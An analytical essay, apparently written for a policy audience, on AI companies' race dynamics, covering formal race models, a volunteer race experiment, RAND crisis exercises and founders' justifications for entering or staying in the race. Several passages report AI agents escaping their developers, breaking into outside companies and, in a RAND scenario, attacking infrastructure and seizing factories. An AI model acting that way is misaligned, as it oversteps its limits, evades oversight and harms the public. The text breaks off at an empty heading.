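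The leading American companies are only a few months apart, so whichever finishes first probably could not prevent the others from building similar systems soon afterwards. The botnet that Amodei fears could come from any company whose agents escape. Being first would help more if the winner's AI could defend everyone else, which is the argument for speed that Pachocki takes most seriously. But a leader who relies on that argument should be able to explain how his company's AI would stop a rival's AI from escaping.

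### Racing to the Precipice

In these examples a leader either builds a system or doesn't, but real leaders can also choose how carefully to build it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models that choice, and many later papers on AI races cite the model.

In their model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random skill level between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

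A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works, where e stands for enmity. A team doesn't care who wins when e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

Armstrong and his co-authors look for the point at which no team would gain by changing its own level of safety. In the simplest case, no team knows any team's skill, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it, so the cut raises its expected utility by εse/μ. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases the cut adds a risk of disaster, which lowers its expected utility by ε/n. The two effects balance at s = μ/(en), so the risk of disaster is 1 − μ/(en). Once μ reaches en, every team chooses complete safety.

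If each team knows only its own skill, weaker teams take more risk to make up for their weakness. A team with skill x chooses safety of x/k, where k = en − e + 1, up to complete safety. If all the teams know each other's skill, the best team wins, but it has to cut safety far enough to keep the runner-up from trying to overtake. Its safety is Δ/e, where Δ is its lead in skill, again up to complete safety. The risk of disaster in each case is:

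| What teams know | Risk when skill matters less | Risk when skill matters more |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 1 − μ/(en), if μ < en | 0, if μ ≥ en |
| Their own skill | 1 − nμ/((n + 1)k), if μ < k | kⁿ/((n + 1)μⁿ), if μ ≥ k |
| Everyone's skill | 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)), if μ < e | 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) + (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)μⁿ), if μ ≥ e |

Setting μ at 2, so that the range of skill is twice what a team can gain by dropping all its precautions, gives these risks:

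| | Nobody's skill known | Own skill known | Everyone's skill known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity between teams always raises the danger or leaves it the same, while the danger falls when skill matters more. Adding teams usually raises the danger, except when teams know only their own skill and skill matters a great deal. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

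In the model by Armstrong and his co-authors, teams that know more about each other's capabilities can, surprisingly, make the race more dangerous. A team that knows nothing about capabilities chooses a level of safety suited to an average situation. One that learns it is weak has a reason to gamble, and one that learns a rival is right behind it has to cut corners on safety to stay ahead. AI companies are fairly close to this last situation, since they publish test results and are often only months apart. This doesn't mean they should know less about each other, because the model leaves out agreements between teams, and companies can't keep an agreement to slow down if they can't tell whether the others are slowing down too.

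*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time and respond to each other, while safety research advances at a steady rate. When the firms' capabilities get ahead of safety, both risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. If this risk is low, the firms race. If it is high, the firm in front pauses until safety or its rival catches up. In between, either racing or pacing can last, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. Pacing is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities for a while, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival notices.

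Fudenberg and Koh find that enough danger stops a race, while Tan finds that it doesn't. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can respond to a rival's pause by pausing too, so a firm that holds back can reduce the danger. In Tan's model, holding back only changes which firm causes the catastrophe.

Another reason not to take the high risks in *Racing to the Precipice* as a forecast for AI companies is that they come from setting enmity to 1, which means that a leader considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The leader in the worked example prefers winning to a rival's win by 0.5, on a scale where winning and disaster are 11 apart, so his enmity in Armstrong's terms is only about 0.05. With two teams like his, full information and μ at 2, the risk of disaster is about 2%. A leader who thinks a disaster would be far worse than losing has much less reason to cut corners, unless skill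 hardly matters and a small cut in safety can decide the race.

### Small prizes, reckless rivals and laggards

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models a race in which a small cut in safety can decide the winner. Each player chooses how tightly to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make a player more likely to win, but the loosest restrictions any player chooses set the chance of a catastrophe for everyone. The loss from a catastrophe is 1, the prize for winning is π, and α measures how strongly a technological advantage affects who wins.

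If the danger rises in a straight line as players loosen their restrictions, the lowest risk that N players can sustain is

1 / [1 + (N²/(N − 1)) × (1 + π/N)/(απ)],

provided that this is below the risk of having no restrictions at all. With two players and a prize worth a tenth of the loss, the risk is 6.7% when α is 3 and 42% when α is 30. So leaders can take enormous risks for a prize they care little about, if a slight edge is likely to win it.

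In this model, all the players end up with equally loose restrictions, and the one who most wants to win sets the level. A more cautious player who kept tighter restrictions would lose ground without making anyone safer, because the danger depends only on the least restricted system. This is close to the unilateralist's curse, in which the least worried of several independent actors decides for them all. As in the worked example, the result depends on the assumption that the dangers don't add up. If each extra reckless system added its own risk, a cautious company could still make the world safer by being careful.

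Polborn also finds that a race is most dangerous with two competitors, as long as nobody values winning more than avoiding a catastrophe, because a slight edge is less likely to beat many rivals than one. But in a later model, in which firms divide limited resources between speed and safety, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026, *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*) find that spreading the industry's resources over more firms shifts them towards speed. So there is no general answer to whether a merger of AI companies would make the race safer.

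They also find that, above a certain number of firms, companies race even though they expect reaching AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in an article by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a company would suffer from a catastrophe whether or not it took part, so it "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". On this account, a chief executive who warns about AI while building it may be sincere.

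Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models such a race. In the model, three companies race from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses top human scientists in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If they all followed a rule chosen for their joint benefit, they would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would fall to about 4%. If only one company adopted the slower pace, its rivals would slow only part of the way, and the industry would get much less of the benefit. These figures show how much companies could gain by coordinating, but they are poor evidence that companies would race at a 75% risk, because Gan takes the speed and the risk from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and sets the strength of competition so that racing at that speed makes sense.

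Races between countries raise similar problems, especially for the side that is behind. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft, models two states that gain knowledge over time. In each period, a state can wait or deploy a version of the technology. More powerful versions are more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster. A state far behind tends to give up, while one that is only somewhat behind and strongly dislikes its opponent will cut corners to catch up. If it does catch up, the overall danger falls. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports a similar tendency among volunteers playing a race game. This tendency could make a company like SpaceX, or a Chinese laboratory six months behind, more willing to take risks than the company in front.

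Safety research can also backfire in Stafford's model. In one numerical example with fairly low enmity, both states always deploy their most powerful version if it has less than about a 17% chance of causing a disaster. Above about 20%, neither deploys it. Reducing the danger from 21% to 16% could therefore make a disaster more likely, because both states would then deploy. Larger improvements would still help. Similarly, a better monitoring tool could make a company leader confident enough to train a model he would otherwise have delayed.

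Other researchers focus on uncertainty about rivals' abilities. *Information Hazards in AI Races* describes competitors dividing resources between performance, which raises the chance of winning, and safety, which lowers the risk of disaster. A 2024 article by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager on international technology races examines how incomplete information about competitors' capabilities affects investment in safety. Company leaders also make this choice with poor information, because rivals may use their best models internally for months before anyone outside sees them.

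### Certain disaster and containable power

Some people think that AI leaders would stop, whatever their rivals did, if they were certain that the next system would kill everyone. Directors who were convinced of this just before a training run would expect going ahead to kill them and their families, so they would see nothing to gain from beating a rival.

The worked example mostly supports this. With separate dangers, a leader stops well before he is certain of disaster, even if he knows a rival will go on. When the danger is the same for everyone and only one system gets built, going on remains slightly better until disaster is certain, but the advantage almost disappears. At a 99% chance of disaster, it is 0.005 on a scale where disaster is a loss of 10. A leader would then stop if he wanted a few more months of life or did not want to be the one who killed everybody.

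But leaders are unlikely ever to be that sure. Their estimates are uncertain, their colleagues disagree, and they may want a particular answer. Polborn gives the example of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Its physicists worried that an explosion might set fire to the atmosphere or the oceans. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, wrote that it would be better to accept Nazi rule than to risk ending humanity. He later said he would stop if the chance was more than about three in a million. The calculated chance was slightly lower, and the project went on. Polborn calls such precision "pure fantasy", because the real question was whether the physicists had chosen the right model of the explosion. Compton's willingness to stop therefore depended on an estimate that nobody could properly check.

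Others argue that talk of danger can speed up a race. A leader may believe that a new system is extremely powerful but that his staff can contain it, study it, and decide later whether to use it. Warnings about its power would then make him want it more and make him more afraid of a rival having it alone. In the worked example, such warnings lower v, the value of a rival's win, without raising p. If v falls from 0.5 to −1, a leader who puts his own danger at 10% goes ahead when he thinks the chance that a rival will do so is above 27%, rather than above 40%.

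These two claims are compatible because they concern different beliefs. A leader who fears that a system will escape its builders has a reason to stop building it, but one who fears what someone else could do with it has a reason to build it first. "AI is dangerous" can mean either, so a leader could hear a warning about losing control and take it as a reason to hurry. This seems more likely if the leader is confident in the company's own controls, and many managers are confident about handling risk in general.

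The two fears are hard to separate, however. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the assumptions that might lead the United States to race for superintelligence also make the race extremely dangerous. If a system is powerful enough to give a country a decisive military advantage, its builders should expect it to be hard to control. A leader who raises his estimate of its power should therefore usually raise p too. The danger may also begin before he decides to use the system, since the Hugging Face agents escaped during a test.

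## What experiments and crisis exercises show

In formal race models, each competitor works out which choice would benefit it most. To see how people actually choose, researchers have paid volunteers to compete in a simplified race and asked officials and experts to role-play an AI crisis.

### A race between volunteers

For an experiment published in July 2026, Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people through Prolific, an online service that pays people to take part in studies. They paired the participants at random and asked each to play a company in a race for "technological supremacy". In each round, both players simultaneously chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a company forward by one step and Unsafe by one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points per round, with 2.4 instead of 1 against a Safe rival and 2 instead of 0.6 against an Unsafe one.

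The game lasted at least five rounds. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so games would last nine rounds on average. The player who had gone furthest by the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

A winner who had chosen Unsafe risked a setback that wiped out everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, for a winner who had chosen Unsafe every time, and half that for one who had chosen it half the time. Players who lost the race could not suffer a setback.

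If both players stick to one choice throughout, they can expect to earn this many points:

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Both Unsafe | Unsafe against a Safe rival | Safe against an Unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 |

At 10%, Unsafe is the better choice whatever the rival does, and two players who both choose Unsafe earn slightly more than two who both choose Safe. At 60% and 90%, this simplified version of the game is a stag hunt, in which each player does best by matching the other's choice.

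### The predictions that failed

Fernández Domingos and Han registered their predictions in May 2024, before collecting any data. They expected people to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected people's general attitude to risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to affect how often people chose Unsafe.

Neither prediction held. After the first round, players chose Unsafe 55.8% of the time in the 60% group and 56.4% of the time in the 90% group. People who picked bolder gambles were no more likely to choose Unsafe. The higher risk made surprisingly little difference, given that it cuts two Unsafe players' expected earnings from about 27 points to 7.

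The researchers then revised their model and added the group with a maximum risk of 10%. Those players chose Unsafe 64% of the time, significantly more than either of the other groups. But they played months later, and 69% of them were South African, compared with 23% of the group with a maximum risk of 60%. When the researchers allowed for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, the differences were no longer significant. So there is only weak evidence that the players responded even to a very large change in risk.

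### What went with Unsafe choices

Fernández Domingos and Han also looked for patterns they had not predicted in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. Searching this way will turn up some patterns by chance, so other researchers need to check the findings with new players.

Players chose Unsafe more often after their rival had done so, and this was the strongest pattern. The coefficient for the rival's last move is 0.86 in the simpler regressions and about 0.6 in the fuller ones. At those values, a player who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time would choose it about 65% to 70% of the time. Players who began with Unsafe also tended to choose it more later. The coefficient for the first-round choice is between 0.21 and 0.29, but it is significant at the 5% level only in the simplest regression.

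The researchers' title names falling behind as a cause of unsafe development, but their evidence for that is weaker. In the simpler regressions, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe. In the fuller ones, the effect of position depends on what both players have just done. Adding up the coefficients from the fullest regression gives the effect of being one step further ahead:

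| Last round | Effect on choosing Unsafe (log-odds) |
|---|---|
| Both chose Safe | −0.30 |
| Player chose Safe, rival chose Unsafe | −0.08 |
| Player chose Unsafe, rival chose Safe | +0.17 |
| Both chose Unsafe | +0.21 |

A negative number means players took fewer risks when ahead and more when behind. This happened only when they had just chosen Safe themselves. Even after both players had chosen Safe, the effect is barely significant in the fullest regression (p = 0.048) and not significant in the version without the first-round choice (p = 0.113). Players who had just chosen Unsafe seem to have done the opposite, taking more risks when they were ahead.

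The researchers had preregistered a different regression, which allows some pairs to be more reckless than others throughout. In that regression, neither the rival's last move (p = 0.057) nor position (p = 0.064) is significant at the 5% level. Players may still have copied their rivals. The researchers paired people at random, so if both members of a pair were reckless throughout, they may well have made each other so, and this regression would then understate the copying. But the result is another reason to place only moderate trust in the finding about rivals' moves, and less in the finding about falling behind.

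Fernández Domingos and Han conclude that policy should aim to reduce competitive pressure. That may be right, but the Unsafe option paid more in every round, and no participants developed the technology without a rival. So nobody can tell how much of the risk-taking came from competition and how much from the extra pay.

### Why copying a rival can pay

To explain the results, the researchers built a model with four strategies:

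- Always Safe
- Always Unsafe
- Conditionally Safe, which starts with Safe and then copies the rival's last move
- Conditionally Antisocial Safe, which starts with Unsafe and then copies the rival's last move

In a simulated population, players tend to switch to strategies that earn more, and occasionally switch at random. When players respond strongly to earnings, Always Unsafe does best if the maximum risk is 10%, starting Unsafe and then copying does best if it is 60%, and starting Safe and then copying does best if it is 90%.

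The Always Safe strategy never lasts because rivals can exploit it too easily. Suppose a player facing a maximum risk of 90% meets an Always Safe rival in a nine-round game. The player can choose Unsafe once and Safe eight times, which wins by half a step with only a 10% chance of a setback and has an expected score of about 99 points. Choosing Safe every time would bring a tie and 59 points. A company could gain in a similar way by taking one safety shortcut early and then being as careful as everyone else.

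The success of Conditionally Safe at 90% is harder to apply to AI. Against a rival who always chooses Unsafe, a player using this strategy stays half a step behind for the whole race. The player loses but cannot suffer a setback, and keeps 16.6 points from a nine-round game. Two players who always choose Unsafe can expect only 6.8 each. Losing to a reckless rival protects a player in this game, but it would not protect a company if the rival's AI system escaped and attacked everyone.

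The model also fits the volunteers' choices only loosely. At a maximum risk of 90%, simulated players who respond strongly to earnings almost never choose Unsafe, but the volunteers chose it more than half the time. The researchers got a better fit by making the simulated players respond weakly to earnings and switch at random more often. This makes it plausible that copying can keep a race going, but it does not establish that the volunteers used these four strategies.

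### How far the volunteers resemble executives

The participants averaged 28 years old and were playing for a £2 prize. Most of them probably had little in common with Altman or Amodei, but the results could still be useful because executives may also copy their rivals.

The differences between the volunteers' choice and a company leader's matter more. The instructions described a technological race and never mentioned AI. The screen showed players exactly how much risk they had built up, so they could not disagree about the danger or talk themselves into a lower estimate, as company leaders often do. A setback harmed only the player who had taken the risk, whereas most of the harm from an escaped AI system would fall on other people. A leader might be more careful than the volunteers to avoid harming others, or less careful because others would bear most of the harm.

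Players also had no way to stop, since the Safe option only slowed their progress. They couldn't talk to each other or make an agreement either. The experiment therefore offers some evidence about how people respond to a rival's speed, but none about whether they would stop if they believed they were losing control.

### Acting out a crisis

Crisis exercises let people talk, bargain and misunderstand each other, but they give researchers much less control over the comparison than experiments do. In Intelligence Rising, a board game about an AI race, typically four teams play governments such as those of the United States and China and companies such as OpenAI or DeepSeek. A game takes four to five hours, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025). Ross Gruetzemacher, one of the game's creators, said that attempts to make it much shorter had not worked.

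The game grew out of a role-play that its designers had run 30 times when they described it in *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019). They hoped it would reveal plausible futures and important decisions, but also educate people and "promote shared visions for beneficial AI". These aims make the players' choices harder to interpret, because a team that slows down may be responding to the danger in the game or to the lesson it thinks the organisers want it to learn. Counting how often teams halt would also be weak evidence about executives, because the number of teams and the length of play vary, and the players need not run an organisation.

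RAND, an American policy research organisation, runs shorter exercises about sudden crises. Each lasts two hours and needs no preparation. Rich Girven of RAND reports that it ran them 52 times across nine scenarios in about a year, with industry leaders among the players. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the total in the hundreds.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of Robot Insurgency, the scenario that bears most directly on loss of control. The 50 participants played senior American officials advising the president, and nobody played the head of an AI company. Seventeen of the participants were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

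At the start of the exercise, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and power and water systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the story, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents with unknown goals carried out the attack, have spread around the world and are taking over factories.

The players' preferred response depended heavily on who they thought was responsible for the attack. If they blamed China, they considered it an act of war and wanted to pre-empt further Chinese action, for example around Taiwan. If they blamed a rogue AI, they wanted to work quickly with China to lock down networks. They saw these responses as incompatible, since the United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its help. Fear of more attacks also pushed them towards aggressive and preventive action, even if it would be disruptive.

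All four groups tried to shut down systems that the agents might have infected, though many players doubted that the government could do so. But shutting down an infected power station is very different from halting AI development. The players did not have to decide whether a company should stop training its next model, so their choices are weak evidence of how often leaders would halt.

The uncertainty about who was responsible now looks realistic, since even OpenAI was slow to trace the Hugging Face break-in to its own agents. The players in RAND's exercise recognised that they would probably need AI companies' help to analyse a rogue agent, because the companies have so much of the expertise. In a real crisis, then, officials would depend on information from executives who might have reasons to delay or soften it.

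The AI Futures Project runs longer exercises, in which people do play the companies. A participant in two of them described opposite results. In one, the American government was more worried about AI, and more competent, than the players thought realistic. It led an international agreement to pause, and the humans won easily. In the other, China was the worried and competent power and found both human extinction and American dominance of AI unacceptable, but the AIs won easily. The participant attributed this to China having much less leverage than the United States.

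### How far the designers decide the result

These two games suggest that who holds a belief matters as well as how strongly they hold it. A worried government can slow a race only if it has some power over the leading companies. But the designers assigned the American and Chinese leaders' beliefs, and the companies' players acted as people expected companies to act. If those players race, it shows that they think real executives would race, but an exercise about executives should test whether they actually would.

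Chance and improvisation also affect the outcome. In the game with the worried Chinese government, the person playing the AIs drew the AIs' goals at random from a set that included both aligned and misaligned ones. Another participant, after more than six hours in an AI Futures exercise, was frustrated that the response to an inventive plan depended on quick rulings by an overworked game master. Whether a pause works in such a game therefore depends on whether the person running it thinks it would.

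Smith and colleagues acknowledge similar choices at RAND. They deliberately emphasised loss of control and made small changes to the scenario and the available courses of action between runs. They used the exercises to find out what information, abilities and plans officials would want in a crisis. This is a sensible use that does not require the players to predict anyone's behaviour accurately.

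In both the experiment and the exercises, people paid close attention to their rivals. The volunteers seemed to copy a rival's risky move, and RAND's players wanted to know whether China was involved before deciding anything. Neither kind of study clearly confirms the fear of falling behind. The volunteers showed that fear only in some circumstances, and it is partly built into the exercises, since a player told that American dominance is unacceptable will naturally worry about falling behind.

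Only the exercises have examined belief in loss of control, and RAND's have come closest to testing its effect. The same participants discussed the attack before and after learning that AI agents were responsible, and finding out changed what they thought the United States should do. But they were told of the agents' role as a fact, after people had died. Company leaders usually have to decide much earlier, on evidence like the strange message board that OpenAI's staff found in June 2026, when it is still easy to believe that nothing much is wrong.

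A better test would use real executives and vary their beliefs at random. Researchers could give half of them an account of agents escaping human control, and the other half an account of an ordinary software failure that did the same damage. Within each half, some would hear that their main rival had paused and others that it was continuing. Comparing the four groups would separate the effect of fearing a loss of control from the effect of fearing a loss in the race, though only in an exercise where executives know that no real company depends on their answers.

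## Acting alone: entering the race, staying in it, stopping first

A leader can start an AI company, keep it going or stop without rivals' agreement. Leaders have defended each choice by citing the danger of AI. The case for starting or continuing also depends on a belief about other people, usually that someone less careful would otherwise lead the race.

### Entering: "someone other than Google"

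In May 2015 Altman emailed Musk that he thought humanity could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". The email appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection of messages from Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and the company's publications. By June, Altman was proposing an organisation that would try to create the first general AI, with safety as a "first-class requirement". OpenAI launched that December.

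Musk feared Google's DeepMind because of who would control AI if it won. In February 2016 he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be really bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". OpenAI had been formed to keep AI out of one man's hands, but within two years its founders were arguing over whether to give Musk control. He had asked for initial control and said his influence would soon fall to about a quarter of the board's votes. In September 2017 Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, another founder, told him that OpenAI's goal was to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", but that the structure he wanted would let him become a dictator.

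The founders also worried that nobody would control it. "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies," Brockman wrote in a January 2018 email, adding that OpenAI was not willing to destroy the world in a down-to-the-wire race. In the same email, he planned to grow OpenAI from about 40 people at the start of 2017 to 900 by the end of 2020.

When Musk's lawsuit came to trial in 2026, he made the danger to humanity central to his account. He testified that he had asked Larry Page, Google's co-founder, what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page said this would be fine so long as AI survived. The Indian Express' *Elon Musk says OpenAI abandoned ‘charity’ mission* reports Musk saying that OpenAI existed because Page had called him a "speciesist" for caring more about people than about AI. Mint's *Elon Musk vs Sam Altman Day 2* reports that he also compared AI to a very smart child,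 which parents cannot really control once it grows up but can raise with the right values. Someone who expects to lose control anyway has a reason to enter the race, because he will care a great deal about whose values the AI learns.

Musk was recalling this more than ten years later, while suing the company, so the emails are better evidence of what the founders thought at the time. *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026) reports a less flattering account from OpenAI's lawyers, who said that Musk had pushed for a for-profit company to compete with Google, tried to gain control of it and left when he failed. The court never settled the matter, because the jury found that Musk had sued too late and the judge dismissed his claims (CBS News, *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*). Musk said he would appeal.

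Founders who enter a race to beat a dangerous rival can easily misjudge the rival. Musk wrote in 2016 that it was "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors". That is sensible for an ordinary business but risky for someone deciding whether to start a dangerous project, because overestimating a rival gives him more reason to begin. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes how this happened to the physicist Joseph Rotblat. In 1939 he realised that uranium could sustain an explosive chain reaction, and he vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out, he decided that the Germans were probably working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which set off Britain's bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat.

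Musk told The Economist's editor in July 2026 that founding OpenAI, and Anthropic's later split from it, had unintentionally accelerated the race he hoped to slow, according to The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026). Both companies are his competitors, so he has reasons to criticise them, but he was also criticising his own decision. The emails suggest one way this could have happened. Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make OpenAI's first researchers "massive counteroffers", and OpenAI raised their salaries by $100,000 each. Andrej Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher who had moved to Musk's car company, Tesla, warned in 2018 that a laboratory that could not compete but published its work might be helping Google "for free". Musk still founded xAI in 2023. The judge remarked that it was "ironic" for him to build a company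 in the same field, given the risks his lawyers wanted to discuss.

By 2022 Altman was using similar reasoning against newcomers. In an email to OpenAI's board, which Willison (2026) reproduces, he proposed releasing a small language model before "Stability [another AI company] or someone else does". He thought this would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it harder for new efforts to get funding. Having fewer competitors might make a race safer, but it would also benefit OpenAI commercially, and the email does not mention safety.

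Anthropic's founders, who came from OpenAI, entered the race with a different justification. Amodei writes that they hoped to lower the risk from every company's models by building carefully, publishing safety techniques and giving other companies a reason to copy them. On this account, changing how rivals behaved mattered more than beating them. But Amodei gave this explanation publicly about six years later, whereas OpenAI's founders were mostly writing to one another.

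### "If we stop, someone worse goes on"

Once a company is in the race, its leaders can use much the same argument for staying. In September 2026 Amodei wrote that not building AI would deprive humanity of its benefits or simply place it "in the hands of authoritarian powers". The employees who signed that summer's petition for a slowdown said no company could ease off alone because of "intense competitive pressure", according to Axios. To show that staying makes the world safer, a leader needs all of these premises:

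1. If the company stops, others will build a similar system at about the same time.
2. They will be less careful than the company would have been.
3. The company will remain more careful while it competes with them.
4. Its presence makes AI safer, either because it finishes first or because it changes what the others do.
5. Its presence does not speed up the race enough to cancel that benefit.

If one company stopped, its rivals would probably continue. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). But rivals might slow down somewhat, as they do in Gan's model when one company slows. Stopping could also speed rivals up. If Anthropic closed, its researchers would look for work elsewhere, and SpaceX could rent the computing power Anthropic uses to someone else.

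There is much less evidence that the other companies are worse. In 2026, agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside companies, and both developers took weeks or months to find some of the break-ins. OpenAI's founders believed they would be more careful than Google, and the people who left to start Anthropic presumably thought they would be more careful than OpenAI. Each group may have been right, but founders come to this belief so readily that their confidence isn't enough evidence for it.

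A careful company may also become less careful as it tries to keep up. As early as 2017, Brockman and Sutskever admitted to Musk and Altman that they had let the prospect of financial returns in two or three years drive their decisions, and that this was why they had not pressed Musk about control of AGI. OpenAI was then a small non-profit, and a company preparing to sell shares to the public faces far greater financial pressure.

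The benefit of staying in the race also depends on whether one system or several get built. Suppose, with invented figures, that a rival's system has a 10% chance of causing a disaster and the careful company's has a 5% chance. If only one system gets built, and each company is equally likely to build it, staying in cuts the risk from 10% to 7.5%. That benefit disappears if the extra competition makes both companies rush and raises each system's risk by a third.

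If both companies build their systems and either can cause the disaster, staying in raises the risk to 14.5%. The careful company can then justify staying in only by making its rival safer. To break even, it has to cut the rival's risk from 10% to 5.3%, or roughly in half. With four such rivals, it would only have to cut each one's risk to 8.8%. So a company that stays in for the sake of safety should care a great deal about how many rivals it can influence.

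### The race to the top

Amodei says one company can strongly influence its rivals. He says a "race to the top" means using competition to make rivals adopt responsible practices, not building safe AI before others can build unsafe AI. Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, and he says that when a few recruits tell another company they turned it down over a particular practice, that company almost always becomes much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

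The clearest public example is Altman's promise to admit embedded evaluators, as Anthropic had. But according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*, neither Altman nor Musk fully endorsed Amodei's plan in their replies, and Musk did not commit to any policy. OpenAI had also just been through the Hugging Face incident, so it might have invited evaluators without Anthropic's example.

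Amodei admits a "real tension" in Anthropic's strategy, because the lead that gives the company more influence also speeds up the field. He thinks Anthropic's record justifies the strategy overall, and says the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Anthropic is running two races at once, one to superintelligence and one to the top, and drawing others into both. He considers Anthropic's own standards, which define the "top", "woefully inadequate". If he is right, the strategy could fail even if every rival copied Anthropic. In the example with one rival, suppose the best known precautions only reduce each system's chance of causing a disaster to 9%. If both companies adopt them, the overall chance of a disaster is 17%, compared with 10% if the careful company had never taken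 part.

Mowshowitz also points out that a company can race to the top from second place. Amodei concedes this in a footnote, but says it works less powerfully. He could reply that the best researchers want to work on the best models, so a company that falls behind will lose the recruits who spread its message, and eventually the revenue it needs for safety research. That is plausible for a company that falls years behind, but much less convincing for one that stays within a few months of the leader, since Anthropic could promise to admit evaluators just as well from there. Amodei would have a stronger case for leading if he could name practices that rivals adopted only because Anthropic was ahead.

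### The unilateralist's curse

People who argue for staying in the race assume that whoever continues without them would be worse. Bostrom and his co-authors describe a "unilateralist's curse", which explains why someone may continue even if everybody is equally careful and wants only what is best for the world. When several people can each take a step that will affect all of them, each estimates whether it would do good, and these estimates contain honest errors. If the step is in fact harmful, most of them may see this, but the step will still happen if just one person overestimates its value and takes it.

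If each of N companies has an independent chance p of wrongly judging a dangerous system safe, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. With p at 20%, the chances are:

| Companies able to build the system | At least one goes ahead | All hold back |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 80% |
| 3 | 49% | 51% |
| 5 | 67% | 33% |
| 10 | 89% | 11% |

The same arithmetic applies to stopping for any reason. If each of five companies has an 80% chance of stopping, the chance that all five stop is only 33%. For that chance to reach 80%, each company would need a nearly 96% chance of stopping.

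Real companies' errors are correlated because the companies use similar tests, hire one another's staff and read the same research. If all five relied on a single test that wrongly passed dangerous systems 20% of the time, the chance that at least one went ahead would be 20%, down from 67% with independent errors. But when the test failed, all five would go ahead, which is much worse if each extra system adds its own danger.

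To counter the curse, Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this situation should become less willing to act alone. They can do this by sharing their evidence, deferring to a law or a vote, or correcting their own estimates. To correct his estimate, a person asks what the step is probably worth if he is the most optimistic of the group. In one version of their model, in which errors have a typical size of 1, a person who is the only one able to act should do so whenever his estimate is above zero. If two people can act, each should do so only if his estimate is above 0.54, and if four can, only if it is above 1.

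For a chief executive, this means treating a rival's caution as evidence. Suppose five companies independently judge whether a system is safe or dangerous, each is right 80% of the time, and the two possibilities start out equally likely. If four conclude that it is dangerous and one that it is safe, the odds that it is dangerous are 64 to 1. The fifth company's leader might see a market opening when he should be asking what he has missed. He would first need to know why the others stopped, because stopping for lack of chips is not evidence of danger.

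A vote among the companies would not be a fair test of opinion either. Bostrom and colleagues note that people who thought a project was a bad idea may never have acquired the means to carry it out, so a vote among those who can would exclude them. The heads of frontier companies decided to build frontier AI. Researchers who refused to join them over safety concerns would have no vote, and neither would the public.

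Acting alone can also do a lot of good. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War even though most colleagues with the same access would probably have disapproved. They answer that people may remember mavericks' successes better than their failures. But their principle doesn't mean a cautious company should keep building because its rivals do. Rivals can still build AI if one company stops, while a single company that goes ahead can expose everyone to the danger.

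### Promises to stop

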